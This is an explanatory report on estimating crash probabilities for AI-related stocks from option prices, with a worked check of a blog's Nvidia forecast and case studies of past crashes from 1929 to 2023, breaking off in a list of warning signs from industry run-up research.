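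The hardest test for any such method is to forecast out of sample, using only data available at the time. The lower bound has an advantage here because it doesn't have to be estimated from past crashes. It forecast crashes better than the risk-neutral probability, two versions rescaled to fit past crashes, and statistical models that could use all 15 company facts, the risk-neutral probability and the lower bound itself. After 2008, the statistical models gave more weight to option prices that implied a high risk of a crash, because such prices had just proved right, and the models kept predicting crashes that did not happen.

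The evidence is weakest at 12 months, the horizon that matters most for AI. The lower bound was still more accurate than the plain risk-neutral probability, but a gap that large could have arisen by chance 10 or 19 percent of the time, depending on how the forecasts were scored.

Martin and Shi also examined whether shares with a high probability of crashing later earned poor returns. Those returns should be low if crashes mostly happen to overpriced shares, and high if investors demand fair compensation for the risk. They found some evidence of higher returns over 12 months. Over shorter periods the link was also positive, but too weak to rule out chance. Martin and Shi consider this indecisive, though it leans towards fair compensation. The evidence also comes from individual large companies, so it does little to settle Samuelson's doubt about whether the market as a whole is priced correctly.

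### Could Nvidia close below $100 in 2026?

*Nvidia Stock Crash Prediction*, a January 2026 blog post from Entropic Thoughts, applies these ideas to a single AI stock. A forecasting contest had asked whether Nvidia would close below $100 on any day that year. The shares were trading at $184.94, so this would require a fall of 46 percent.

The blogger first tried a model based on how much the shares had moved in 2025, which put the chance of a fall to $100 near zero. But the same model gave a 23 percent chance of a drop to $130, and a drop that large would suggest that the market had become more volatile, making a fall to $100 more likely. Option traders have to allow for changes in volatility, so the blogger then used option prices.

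The option in question was a call, which gives the right to buy at the strike. It had a strike of $100, ran for 340 days and cost $92.90. A call carries the same information as a put with the same strike and date, because a put plus the share pays the same as a call plus enough cash to cover the strike. The blogger modelled the share price as a tree in which it rises by a factor of e^σ or falls by a factor of e^(−σ) each day. The weight on a rise is

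p = (e^r − e^(−σ)) / (e^σ − e^(−σ))

where r is the daily safe return. This is a risk-neutral probability, chosen so that the share earns the safe return on average. Working backwards through the tree from the last day gives a price for the option, and the blogger tried different values of σ until that price matched the market's.

The answer was a daily volatility of 3.1 percent. Options with strikes from $80 to $120 gave between 3.5 and 3.0 percent, highest at the lowest strike. A one-month option with a strike nearer the current price gave only 2.2 percent. On a graph, implied volatility often curves upwards as the strike moves away from the current price. Traders call this curve a volatility smile, which explains the title of Martin and Shi's paper.

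The blogger then ran the tree forwards 5,000 times and found that about 24 percent of the runs reached $100. An adjustment from the Bank of England working paper lowered this to 14 percent. The blogger thought that was probably still too high for Nvidia and settled on 10 percent.

The arithmetic does not quite hold up. If volatility is constant, a standard formula gives the chance that a price touches a lower level at some point:

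P(touch) = N((b − νT) / (σ√T)) + e^(2νb/σ²) × N((b + νT) / (σ√T))

N is the cumulative normal distribution, T is 340 days and b is ln(100 / 184.94), or −0.615. The average daily change in the logarithm of the price, ν, is r − σ²/2. With the post's σ of 0.031 and r of 0.00016, the first term is 0.188 and the second is 0.155, which add up to a chance of about 34 percent that the price touches $100. Counting only closing prices lowers the chance to about 33 percent.

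The post's 24 percent comes from using 240 days in the formula. The period has roughly 240 trading days, but the 3.1 percent came from dividing the option's life into 340 steps. With fewer steps, each step has to be larger, which brings the answer back to about a third.

The first term of the formula is also the chance that the price ends the period below $100, about 19 percent. The two-put method gives a similar answer, 17 percent. At the post's volatilities, a put with a strike of $110 is worth about $6.39 and one with a strike of $90 about $3.18. The 17 percent comes from dividing the difference between these values by the $20 gap between the strikes and adding interest.

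The share price is much more likely to touch $100 than to end below it because it can recover. Once it has fallen to $100, it is about as likely to finish above that level as below it. In the Nvidia calculation, the 34% chance of touching $100 is made up of a 19% chance of ending below it and a 15% chance of touching it and then recovering.

This matters for the adjustment too. De Vincent-Humphreys and Noss compared the probabilities implied by options with the prices that followed, and fitted a curve that turns one into the other. Their curve concerns the price on the day the options expire, so it suits the 19 percent chance of ending below $100 and not the chance of touching it. The post's approximation to the curve is

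0.284p + 1.625p² − 0.909p³

which turns 0.188 into 0.105. A rough version of Martin and Shi's lower bound agrees. If the S&P 500's returns follow a bell curve in logarithms with an implied volatility of 18 percent a year, the bound is about 11 percent.

A 10 percent chance was therefore a sensible estimate of Nvidia ending the period below $100, but the contest was about whether it would close below $100 on any day in the period. If we keep volatility at 3.1 percent and raise the share's average return until the chance of ending below $100 falls to 10.5 percent, the formula gives a 23 percent chance of touching $100 at some point. This calculation probably overcorrects for risk, since it assumes an average return of 30 percent in under a year.

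With the lower volatility of 2.2 percent from the one-month option and an average return of 15 percent a year, the chance of touching falls to 11 percent. The blogger's final figure is defensible if Nvidia was going to be about as volatile all year as traders expected it to be in January, but too low if the volatility implied by the long-dated options was right.

Nvidia's shares had fallen a long way by 4 December but had not closed below $100. Their record close was $239.24, on 6 October (Morningstar, *Nvidia on Track for Lowest Close Since July 2025*, 2026). They closed at $145.98 on 19 November (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low*, 2026) and fell 14 percent the next day, to about $125.50. They rebounded by almost 38 percent from a low of $124.50 (*Nvidia-Aktie nach +20%*, 2026) before falling again. On 4 December they fell 7.8 percent to about $139, a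 drop that Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) linked to a late quarterly report.

The shares fell 48 percent from the October record to 20 November, slightly more than the 46 percent the contest required, but from a higher starting price. A given percentage fall from whatever peak a share may reach is more likely than the same fall from today's price, so a forecaster needs a different calculation to estimate its probability. Nvidia's share price that year can't show which estimate was best, because a share with a one-in-three chance of touching $100 would still usually stay above it.

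### Limits of the method

Investors trade few options that expire more than a year or two ahead, and Martin and Shi tested no horizon longer than 12 months. Worries about AI investment often concern the next several years, so a forecaster has to make assumptions to extend one-year probabilities over that longer period.

Few people trade options with very low strikes either, though these matter most for estimating the chance of a large crash. The Nvidia call shows how sensitive the results can be to the interest rate. Most of its $92.90 price was the value of being able to buy a $185 share for $100. At the safe return of 3.6 percent a year that the post mentions, the insurance part was worth about $4.66, which implies a daily volatility of 3.1 percent. But the post's code applies a daily rate meant for trading days to all 340 calendar days. This reduces the insurance part to $2.67 and the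 implied volatility to 2.7 percent, and the chance of touching $100 falls from about a third to about a quarter. That change is as large as the effect of some of the adjustments for risk.

Options also have two prices, one for buyers and one for sellers, and the true value could be anywhere between them. Zhuang (2026), in *The Risk-Neutral Crash Frontier*, used weekly quotes on S&P 500 options from 2013 to 2023 to find which combinations of crash probability and crash depth the two prices allow. Considering probability and depth together ruled out a median of 36.6 percent of the combinations that separate limits on each had left open. Adding every lower strike to the eight nearest the crash threshold narrowed the range by a further 5 to 18 percent. Even for a major index, the quotes leave a range of risk-neutral probabilities before any correction for risk. Beyond the last available strike,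 Martin and Shi have to assume that implied volatility stays flat.

The correction depends on what is assumed about the investor. Martin and Shi set γ at 2 because that value came close to giving the best forecasts for the market as a whole. Doubling it to 4 would lower the smaller of the two Apple probabilities from 3.2 to 2.0 percent. They also accept that a better model would include wealth held outside the S&P 500. If investors would lose their jobs or much of the value of their stakes in private companies in an AI crash, they would pay more for insurance than the formula assumes, and the real probability would be lower than the formula gives.

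An AI crash would also hit many companies at once. Martin and Shi average their probabilities across industries, but the average for chipmakers is the chance that a typical chipmaker's shares fall by 20 percent. The chance that all chipmakers' shares fall together is smaller, and it can't be calculated from options on single shares.

A perfect correction would still recover only what the assumed investor believes. If that investor is too optimistic about AI, the probability will be too low, so a forecaster cannot use it alone to check whether the market has the risk right. The best reason to trust such beliefs is that they roughly matched how often large companies' shares crashed between 1996 and 2022. It is less certain that they still do. *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk* (Li and Wang, 2026) studied a related signal, the extra implied volatility of low-strike puts, which used to predict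 poor returns over the following month. The link was strong in 2015–2019 but no longer statistically significant from 2023, when AI and the largest technology companies dominated the market. Because that signal predicts average returns, it could have weakened while crash forecasts stayed accurate.

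## Did markets price past crashes that many people expected?

Markets priced in the risk of some famous crashes but not others. In 1929, lenders charged share buyers high interest on loans because of the risk of a crash, and option traders charged heavily for protection against one for most of the year before October 1987. But the cost of insuring subprime mortgage debt stayed flat through 2006, even as American house prices began to fall.

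Even a correctly priced risk sometimes comes true, so a crash alone doesn't show that markets mispriced it. Evidence of mispricing has to come from what investors could have known at the time, such as a good reason to think the probability they assigned to a crash was too low, or two different prices for the same thing. Six well-known crashes also can't show how often warnings come true, because many other warnings were not followed by a crash.

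### 1929: lenders and share buyers disagreed

Investors had public warnings before the 1929 crash. Several company presidents announced that their own shares were grossly overvalued, as Rappoport and White (1991) recount in *Was There a Bubble in the 1929 Stock Market?* On 5 September, the business forecaster Roger Babson told a conference that a crash was coming. Others disagreed, and on 22 October a New York Times headline reported the economist Irving Fisher's view that share prices were low.

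The best evidence of how anyone priced the risk comes from loans. Many investors put down only part of a share's price, known as the margin, and borrowed the rest from a broker. The broker borrowed from a bank or at the stock exchange's money desk, and pledged the shares as security. These brokers' loans grew from $4.4 billion at the start of 1928 to $8.5 billion on 1 October 1929.

A bank that lends 60 against shares worth 100 gets its money back unless the shares lose more than 40 percent before it can sell them. In effect, the bank has sold the borrower a put option with a strike of about 60, and the extra interest it charges is the price of that put.

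Rates on brokers' loans usually stayed close to other short-term interest rates, but in 1928 and 1929 they rose far above them, even though share prices had not become more volatile. Margins for ordinary customers rose from around 25 percent to 40 or 50 percent during the boom, and lenders were probably also demanding more security from brokers, which should have lowered the rates.

Rappoport and White explained the high rates with a model in which part of the share price is a bubble. If the bubble is smaller than the margin, the lender is safe and charges the normal rate. Once it is larger, the lender needs roughly

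c = (ρ + φL) / (1 − φ)

Here c is the interest rate on brokers' loans, and ρ is the return the lender could earn elsewhere, including a normal premium for risk. φ is the probability that, in a given period, the bubble bursts and the borrower cannot provide more cash. L is the fraction of the loan that the lender loses if that happens.

If a share price of 100 includes a bubble of 60, and a lender has lent 60 against the share, a burst leaves the share worth 40 and the lender loses a third of the loan. With a required return (ρ) of 1.25 percent a quarter and a 2.5 percent chance of a burst each quarter (φ), the lender has to charge 2.14 percent a quarter. That is about 8.5 percent a year, compared with 5 percent if there were no risk of a burst.

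The 2.5 percent is Rappoport and White's estimate from quarterly data. Borrowers usually met demands for more cash, and the two economists thought it hard to argue that lenders expected more than 5 percent of these demands to fail. On that assumption, lenders must have put the chance of the bubble bursting in any one quarter at 50 percent or more. Monthly data gave a lower figure of at least 9 percent a month, or about 25 percent a quarter. These estimates are rough, but both imply that lenders thought a collapse within a year was more likely than not.

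If the lenders were right, share buyers were taking a bad bet. Under the earlier formula for a rational bubble, a bubble with a 50 percent chance of bursting each quarter has to double every quarter to break even, but the estimated bubble grew by 22 percent. The bet looks much closer to fair in the monthly version, where the bubble grew by about 30 percent a quarter and needed 33 percent to break even. The size of the mispricing therefore depends on which estimate one trusts.

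In a 1994 sequel, *Was the Crash of 1929 Expected?*, the same two economists explicitly treated the loans as options and calculated their implied volatility. According to *Anticipating the Stock Market Crash of 1929* (White, 2006), the loan terms showed well before October that a crash of 25 to 50 percent was possible.

*In Search of Stock Market Bubbles* (Stone, Liu and Santoni, 1995) objected that this case for a bubble rested solely on one interpretation of the gap between interest rates. The objection is reasonable because lenders can also charge more when borrowers want more money than is available, so high loan rates don't necessarily mean that anyone expected a crash.

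Stockbrokers also seem to have had doubts. A broker needed a seat on the New York Stock Exchange to trade there, and a seat should become more valuable when trading is heavy and prices are rising. White estimated that a seat should have cost $675,000 in July 1929, but the actual price was $575,000, after adjusting for an increase in the number of seats. Brokers may have foreseen trouble or worried about competition from the new members. Seat prices have not generally helped to forecast the market.

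Other investors were extremely optimistic at the same time. A closed-end fund owns a portfolio of shares and sells a fixed number of shares in itself, so its price can differ from the value of what it holds. Bradford De Long and Andrei Shleifer, whom White cites, found that in the third quarter of 1929 the median established fund cost 47 percent more than its holdings, which buyers could have bought directly. This is the clearest mispricing in any of the six cases because identifying it doesn't require a forecast.

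The Dow Jones index of leading industrial shares peaked at 381 on 3 September 1929 and ended the year at 248, a fall of 35 percent, which was well within the range implied by the loans. But by 1932 the index had dropped to 41, almost 90 percent below its peak. According to The American Conservative, the economy had shrunk by a third by 1933 and unemployment had reached 25 percent.

The lenders came through the crash itself well. Only 0.16 percent of stock exchange members failed in 1929, fewer than in an average year earlier in the decade, partly because the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent freely to banks. Lenders don't seem to have priced in the Depression, which Rappoport and White, citing later research, call unexpected and unpredictable.

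### 1987: the fear came too early

On 19 October 1987 American shares lost about 23 percent in a day, which left them about a third below their peak of two months earlier. Some officials, including Paul Volcker, who had chaired the Federal Reserve until that August, had worried about parallels with the 1920s, but most of Wall Street was optimistic. The Village Voice's *The Crack-Up* (2020), a republished account from the time, reports that no newsletter advertising in the financial weekly Barron's was pessimistic. When prices slipped in late August, analysts thought a correction of 5 or 10 percent was likely and would be healthy.

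Option traders had been more worried, though not just before the crash. *The Crash of '87* (Bates, 1991) examined the prices of options on S&P 500 futures from 1985 to 1987 and found that puts with strikes well below the current price became unusually expensive in the year before the crash.

Bates also fitted a model in which prices can jump. An ordinary bell curve leaves almost no room for a day like 19 October. If volatility is 20 percent a year, a typical daily move is about 1.3 percent, and a fall of 23 percent is 18 times as large. A jump-diffusion model adds occasional sudden moves to the ordinary small ones. A standard version is

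dS / S = (μ − λk̄) dt + σ dZ + k dq

S is the price, μ is its average growth rate and σ dZ is its ordinary random movement. dq is usually 0 but equals 1 when the price jumps, and k is the size of the jump. On average there are λ jumps a year, of average size k̄. If traders fear a crash, the model fits option prices best when the average jump is a large fall.

The fitted model implied that from October 1986 to August 1987, traders expected a crash and thought large falls more likely than equally large rises. But Bates found, using both methods, no strong fears of a crash in the two months before it happened.

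Buying put options a year before the 1987 crash would not have helped much. The S&P 500 ended October 1986 at about 244, rose to 337 in August 1987, and closed at about 225 on the day of the crash. A one-year put bought at the end of October 1986 with a strike 10 percent below the index, or about 220, would have expired worthless despite the crash. To profit, an investor had to keep buying puts at higher strikes as the market rose.

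The option prices can't show whether traders foresaw the crash and then lost confidence in that forecast. Traders may have judged a lasting danger correctly and misjudged its timing. But the high put prices might also have reflected a greater dislike of risk or more demand for insurance, rather than a likelier crash. Some large investors also relied on portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fall that was supposed to protect them as a put would, but it failed badly in the crash. If they trusted it, they had less reason to pay for real puts.

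Other insiders gave no warning before the 1987 crash. White cites research that found that seats on the New York Stock Exchange earned unusually high returns in the year before it, the opposite of 1929. After a crash, people can usually find one market where prices seemed to reflect worry beforehand, so a single signal of this kind shouldn't count for much.

The wider harm was small. Frum recalls in *The Great Crash* that no recession followed and the market soon recovered, so investors learned that a crash is a time to buy.

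### 2000: the warning was more than three years early

On 5 December 1996, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. The Nasdaq index was at about 1,300. It rose to 5,049 on 10 March 2000, then fell 78 percent to 1,114 in October 2002.

At its lowest, the Nasdaq was only 14 percent below its level when Greenspan spoke. The S&P 500 bottomed at 777 in that crash, still above the 744 it stood at on the day of the speech in December 1996. Someone who sold the wider market because of the warning and waited to buy back at a lower price would have waited until the next crash, in 2009. The economist Robert Shiller had much better luck with timing, since his book *Irrational Exuberance* came out in the month the Nasdaq peaked.

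Investors disagreed about whether economic fundamentals justified share prices during the dot-com boom. White's *Bubbles and Busts* (2004) describes optimists who thought they did but could not agree on which fundamentals, and sceptics who kept issuing warnings. White also found that seats on the New York Stock Exchange lost 25 percent of their value between August 1999 and the Nasdaq's peak, though few seats changed hands and each sale price was a weaker signal than in 1929. Some hedge funds that doubted the prices held technology shares anyway.

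The size of the boom does not settle whether investors had allowed for the crash. Between the speech and the peak, the Nasdaq rose by an average of 52 percent a year. Suppose investors expected that gain in every year without a crash, and a loss of 78 percent in a year with one. If they required a return of 8 percent, the fair probability of a crash would satisfy

1.52(1 − q) + 0.22q = 1.08

which gives a q of about one in three each year. Investors who were that frightened could have bought Nasdaq shares all the way up and considered the price fair. So could investors who had never thought about a crash and expected the good years to go on. Both groups would have produced the same chart.

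To judge whether the Nasdaq was overpriced at its peak, a forecaster would have to know what investors believed about profits. Pástor and Veronesi's model of uncertain growth could plausibly justify the index's peak price but not Amazon's or Priceline's, so there is a good case that investors overpriced some companies. Economists still can't rule out that the index as a whole was fairly priced and then fell on bad news.

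Frum describes the recession that followed as mild and brief. That was surprisingly little damage for a 78 percent fall, and much less than the housing crash caused a few years later.

### 2005 to 2008: the right loss with the wrong probability

The subprime crisis best shows how professionals arrive at a wrong price, because they wrote down their probabilities. Subprime mortgages were home loans to borrowers with poor credit records, and banks packaged them into securities for investors. By 2005 economists were openly debating whether houses were overpriced.

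Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, asked why investors had not expected the wave of foreclosures. They split the problem into two parts:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

The growth rate of foreclosures (df/dt) depends on how strongly they respond to house prices (df/dp) and how fast house prices change (dp/dt). Investors could have misjudged either.

They mostly understood the first. In August 2005, analysts at one large bank estimated how a typical package of subprime loans would perform in five scenarios for house prices, and gave each scenario a probability.

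| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 11% | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | 8% | 15% |
| Base | slowing to 5% | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then 5% | 15% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then 5% | 5% |

In the meltdown scenario, the analysts expected losses of 17.1 percent of the money lent. House prices over the next three years did slightly worse than the scenario assumed, and by 2008 market prices implied that similar packages of loans would lose between 17 and 22 percent. The forecast of losses was accurate, but the analysts had given the scenario a probability of only 5 percent and did not discuss its consequences in their report. *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster* quotes a passage from *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) that identifies the bank as Lehman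 Brothers, whose collapse in September 2008 became the low point of the crisis. Foote, Gerardi and Willen add that only the meltdown scenario threatened securities rated AAA, the safest grade.

Investors who know how bad a crash would be will still demand little extra yield if they think it is very unlikely. A 17.1 percent loss with a probability of 5 percent adds only 0.86 percent of the loan's value to the expected loss. At a probability of 25 percent, it would add 4.3 percent, and investors would have demanded a much higher yield.

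The meltdown was five times as likely if its real probability was 25 percent rather than 5 percent, so the fact that it happened suggests the bank's 5 percent estimate was too low, but doesn't prove it. The analysts' reasoning is a stronger reason to doubt such low estimates. At another bank, analysts called the risk of a national fall in house prices "remote" because prices had not fallen year over year since at least 1972. That is a short record for judging a rare event, and it covered a period when general inflation hid falls in the real value of houses. Analysts at a third bank pointed this out in November 2005.

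There was also enough data to judge how borrowers would behave. Gerardi and colleagues built a model of foreclosures in Massachusetts using only data from 2000 to 2004, when house prices were rising. Given the later path of house prices, it predicted about 85 percent of the foreclosures up to the end of 2007 among people who had taken out subprime loans in 2004, and 63 percent among those who had done so in 2005. Löffler, a finance professor at Ulm, argued that the surprise came from risk managers failing to use traditional risk models, or from their superiors overruling them, rather than from the models themselves.

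The rating agency Standard & Poor's made a different mistake. It was optimistic about subprime debt because it thought a housing crash would do little damage. In September 2005 it tested a scenario in which house prices fell by 30 percent for half of the loans and 10 percent for the rest, and it expected losses of only 5.8 percent and no downgrades of investment-grade securities. Analysts at one of the banks objected that their own figure for the same scenario was more than twice as high. The bank was still optimistic about subprime debt because it thought a crash was unlikely.

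Perhaps the bankers knew there was a housing bubble and sold the securities anyway because they were paid to. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by examining the bankers' own house purchases. It took a sample of securitisation managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and traced their purchases in public records. It compared them with share analysts who did not cover homebuilders and lawyers who did not specialise in property.

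If the managers had known that a crash was coming, they should have sold homes from 2004 to 2006, or at least avoided buying more. Instead they increased their exposure to housing, especially by buying second homes and moving to more expensive homes. Their homes did significantly worse as investments than those of the other two groups. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see the managers' other investments, which might have included bets against housing. The managers were also not subprime borrowers, so their home purchases provide little evidence of what they thought about that part of the market. But the findings are hard to reconcile with a widespread secret belief in a crash, and suggest that the probability in the bank's table was an honest estimate.

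Market prices also reacted slowly. The ABX index tracked the cost of insuring subprime securities against losses. House prices were falling by the end of the third quarter of 2006, and investors could see the figures by the end of the year. The cost of insuring securities rated BBB, a much riskier grade than AAA, did not change in 2006 and began to rise only in the first quarter of 2007. AAA securities first showed signs of trouble in August 2007. Even investors who correctly understood the relationship between house prices and losses waited for the fall in house prices to appear in the data, and until September 2007 some analysts kept announcing that house prices were stabilising.

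House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 percent. The S&P 500 lost 57 percent from October 2007 to March 2009, in the worst financial crisis since the Great Depression. Few people had worked out how the danger would spread. In a brief remark in a long 2005 report, analysts at one bank noted that downgrades of safe-looking securities could be "disastrous" for investors who had to value them at market prices, even if hardly any defaulted. Gerardi and colleagues found no analyst who had worked out the whole sequence of events in 2005 or 2006.

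### February 2020: shares at a record during an epidemic

In early 2020, warnings about COVID-19 came more from doctors and newspapers than from financiers. The United States confirmed its first case on 21 January, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. On 12 February the media reported 14,000 new cases in the Chinese province of Hubei, and a week later the S&P 500 closed at a record high.

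A record price does not prove that investors ignored the epidemic. If they saw a 5 percent chance of a 34 percent fall, the expected loss was only 1.7 percent, which a little good news elsewhere could have hidden. Option prices are more revealing. The VIX index measures the implied volatility of S&P 500 options over the next 30 days, and it closed at around 14, well below its historical average of about 20. Ignoring interest and dividends, it is related to the possible returns by

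VIX² ≈ (2 / T) × E*[R − 1 − ln R]

R is the index's gross return over the period T, here 30 days or 0.082 years, and E* is again the risk-neutral average. With the VIX entered as 0.14, the average of the expression in brackets must be about 0.0008. A fall of 34 percent makes R equal to 0.66 and the expression equal to 0.0755. Since the expression is never negative, the risk-neutral probability of such a fall within the month was at most 0.0008 / 0.0755, or about 1 percent, and it could be that high only if the index would otherwise not move at all.

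By 23 March the S&P 500 had fallen 34 percent. With hindsight 1 percent looks far too low, but investors had little history to go on. American shares have moved by more than 2.5 percent on 1,143 days since 1900, and newspapers attributed none of those before 2020 to a pandemic. Earlier outbreaks of new diseases had mostly died down without hurting markets. Still, investors could see that the virus might spread beyond China, and many seem to have waited until it did. It is hard to say what probability they should have used on 19 February.

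The evidence of mispricing is stronger for the weeks that followed. Ing-Haw Cheng examined VIX futures, contracts whose payoff depends on the VIX's level on a later date. For each day, he forecast the VIX from its past behaviour, using only data available at the time, and subtracted the forecast from the futures price. The difference should normally be positive, because the price includes a premium for insurance against volatility.

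*Volatility markets underreacted to the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Cheng, 2020) reports that towards the end of February, VIX futures, which act as insurance against market turmoil, began selling for less than the forecast value of the VIX. On 2 March, with the VIX at 33, the futures contract expiring on 18 March cost 26, while the forecast was just over 30. On 12 March, the day after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, the VIX reached 75. The same contract cost 58 against a forecast of 65, and it settled at 70. A trader who bought the April contract at the end of February would have doubled their money in a month.

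A single profitable trade could have been luck, so Cheng tested the signal on the whole history of VIX futures since 2004. A strategy of buying the futures when they looked cheap and selling them when they looked expensive earned 3.5 percent a month after trading costs and an adjustment for its exposure to the stock market. The futures had also looked too cheap in the autumn of 2008. These findings still depend on his risk adjustment being right, which is the joint-hypothesis problem. But a risk premium can hardly explain why the futures looked too cheap, since it would have made them more expensive.

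Cheng's method uses the past behaviour of the VIX, so it shows that traders reacted too slowly once they were alarmed, but not that they should have been alarmed earlier. The recession that came with the crash is also weak evidence about pricing, because the disease and the measures against it caused most of the damage, and shares were back at a record by August.

### March 2023: losses in the published accounts

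Deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, grew rapidly in 2020 and 2021, and the bank put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. Accounting rules let a bank carry bonds at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature, so most of the loss did not reduce the bank's reported capital. The bank did disclose the bonds' market value in the notes to its accounts. Its report for the third quarter of 2022 showed an unrealised loss of almost $16 billion on these bonds, roughly equal to its shareholders' equity.

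Some investors betting against the bank had drawn attention to the loss by January 2023. The shares had already fallen by about two-thirds during 2022, to $230, so shareholders had noticed that the bank was in trouble. But the shares then rose to close at $268 on 8 March. That evening the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and needed to raise new capital. The next day the shares fell 60 percent and depositors withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March, and shareholders lost nearly everything.

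The price of $268 could have been reasonable. If depositors had stayed and kept accepting low interest, the bank could have held the bonds until they paid out in full. Its low-interest deposits were a valuable asset that did not appear in the accounts. If the shares would have been worth $300 without a run on the bank and nothing after one, a price of $268 implied about an 11 percent chance of a run. But nobody knows whether $300 was the right figure, so we can't infer from the share price what probability investors had in mind.

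They may still have underestimated how fast a run could happen. More than 90 percent of the deposits were above the $250,000 limit for federal insurance, and many depositors were start-ups with the same investors and sources of news. Each had good reason to withdraw its money if it expected the others to do so. The bond losses were public to the nearest million, but the timing of a run depended on when depositors reacted to them.

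Regulators closed Signature Bank in New York two days later, and the government protected all deposits at both banks. First Republic, another bank with many large deposits and long-term loans, failed on 1 May. The government's rescue limited the wider damage, and the failures did not lead to a crisis on the scale of 2008.

### What investors misjudged

Investors were usually better at judging how much a crash would cost than how likely it was or when it would come.

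| Crash | What they misjudged most | Had they mispriced the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Eventual size, and spread to the economy | Yes for closed-end funds, probably for shares generally |
| 1987 | Timing | Evidence can't tell |
| 2000 | Timing, and perhaps future profits | Probably for some companies, unclear for the whole index |
| 2005–2008 | Probability, then spread | Probably |
| 2020 | Probability, then how fast the danger was growing | Yes for VIX futures in March, unclear for shares in February |
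| 2023 | Timing and speed of the run | Evidence can't tell |

This pattern arises because analysts can work out the loss in a given scenario from the contracts and from how people have behaved in milder versions of it, but they cannot work out the scenario's probability that way. The mortgage analysts had never seen a national fall in house prices, but they had seen that borrowers in towns with weak housing markets defaulted more often. To estimate the probability of a national fall, they used the recent past, which contained no example. A recent record without crashes is what one would expect whether crashes are impossible or happen every fifty years.

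Economists could identify the two clearest cases of mispricing without making a judgement about a rare event. They could compare the prices of closed-end funds with the value of the shares those funds held, much as they could compare Royal Dutch Shell's two share prices. Cheng could compare VIX futures with forecasts on thousands of days, most of them uneventful. Neither comparison is possible for a whole stock market before a single crash.

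The cases also suggest that a risk can be priced into one contract and not into another, so anyone who says that a risk is "in the price" should specify which price. In the summer of 1929, lenders demanded protection against a collapse while the public paid a premium for funds full of the same shares. Loan rates were among the most closely watched figures in finance, so share buyers could easily have known that lenders were nervous, but they bought anyway.

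How much a crash hurt the wider economy had little to do with how far shares fell. A mild recession followed the Nasdaq's 78 percent fall, and no recession followed in 1987, when the market lost a third of its value in two months. Losses on subprime mortgages did far more harm, because banks and other heavily indebted investors held the securities and their own lenders stopped trusting them.

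## How well do bubble warnings predict crashes?

Some warning signs predict crashes, but they predict timing and average returns poorly. When shares in an American industry had at least doubled in two years and far outperformed the market, they later crashed about half the time. In the other cases, the shares gained so much that investors who switched to the wider market at the first warning did no better, on average, than those who kept their shares.

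Much of this research tries to meet a challenge from Fama, who doubted that share prices have bubbles at all. In his Nobel lecture he defined a bubble as an irrational strong rise in prices that implies a predictable strong fall. In 2016 he said he wanted "a systematic way of identifying" bubbles, which he thought nobody had found. A fair test has to set a rule in advance, find every boom that fits it, and count how many crashed. Listing warnings that came true is not enough, because people remember those and forget the rest. Even Greenspan's famous warning came more than three years early.

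### Forty booms in American industries

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) ran such a test on American shares sorted into 48 industries. They looked for every case between 1928 and 2012 in which, over two years, an industry's shares returned at least 100 percent and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50 percent over five years, to exclude recoveries from a slump.

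Only 40 run-ups fitted the rule. A crash meant a fall of at least 40 percent that started within two years after the run-up.

| What followed | Number of run-ups | Average return after one year | Average return after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 21 | −5% | −42% |
| No crash | 19 | 21% | 46% |
| All run-ups | 40 | 7% | 0% |

Greenwood and colleagues found that crashes were more likely after bigger run-ups. The probability of a crash was 20 percent after an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points in two years, 53 percent after 100 points, and 80 percent after 150. These probabilities were higher than would be expected from the industries' past volatility.

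The 21 crashes come from only about eight periods, because several industries often boomed together. For example, cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities all count separately in 1928 and 1929, as do computer hardware, software and electronic equipment in 1999. Greenwood and colleagues allowed for this overlap in their statistics, but the 21 crashes still provide less evidence than 21 independent ones would.

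They also repeated the test on shares outside the United States from 1987 to 2012. Of the 107 run-ups they found in 31 countries, 53 crashed. This check is useful but not fully independent, because many countries shared the dot-com boom and the commodity boom that ended in 2008.

### How can crashes be predictable when returns are not?

An average can stay the same while the outcomes behind it spread further apart. Over two years, the American run-ups gave

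0.525 × (−42%) + 0.475 × 46% ≈ 0

An investor who held shares in such an industry had roughly even odds of losing 40 percent or gaining almost half. The market returned about 0 percent over the same periods, so on average the industries did no worse than other shares. Fama was right that a sharp rise alone does not predict unusually low returns, but it does predict a much higher chance of a crash.

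Timing makes the warning harder to use. The industries that went on to crash rose another 30 percent on average, peaking about six months after the warning. Software shares met the rule in March 1999. An investor who sold $100 worth then would have missed a rise to $159 over the next 11 months, but avoided the later fall to about $64.

However, an average return of zero may not have compensated investors for a one-in-two chance of a crash. Safe Treasury bills returned about 10 percent over the same two-year periods. For the run-ups to match that on average, the industries that escaped a crash would have had to gain more than 65 percent, not 46. Investors may have underpriced the risk. The shortfall could also be due to chance, because the outcomes varied so widely that the average has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, even if all 40 run-ups were independent.

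The wider market returned less than Treasury bills by the same margin. This fits Samuelson's view that investors price shares relative to each other better than they price the market as a whole, but a few bad periods for shares would produce the same result.

### Signs that separated crashes from lasting booms

Fama's argument concerned only the weak form of market efficiency, which is about past prices. Investors in a boom can see much more than past prices, so Greenwood and colleagues asked whether other public information could distinguish the 21 booms that crashed from the 19 that lasted.

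Several could. The run-ups that ended in a crash were more likely to have:

- rising volatility
- companies issuing a lot of new shares
- young companies' shares rising faster than older ones'
- a rising ratio of price to earnings in the whole market
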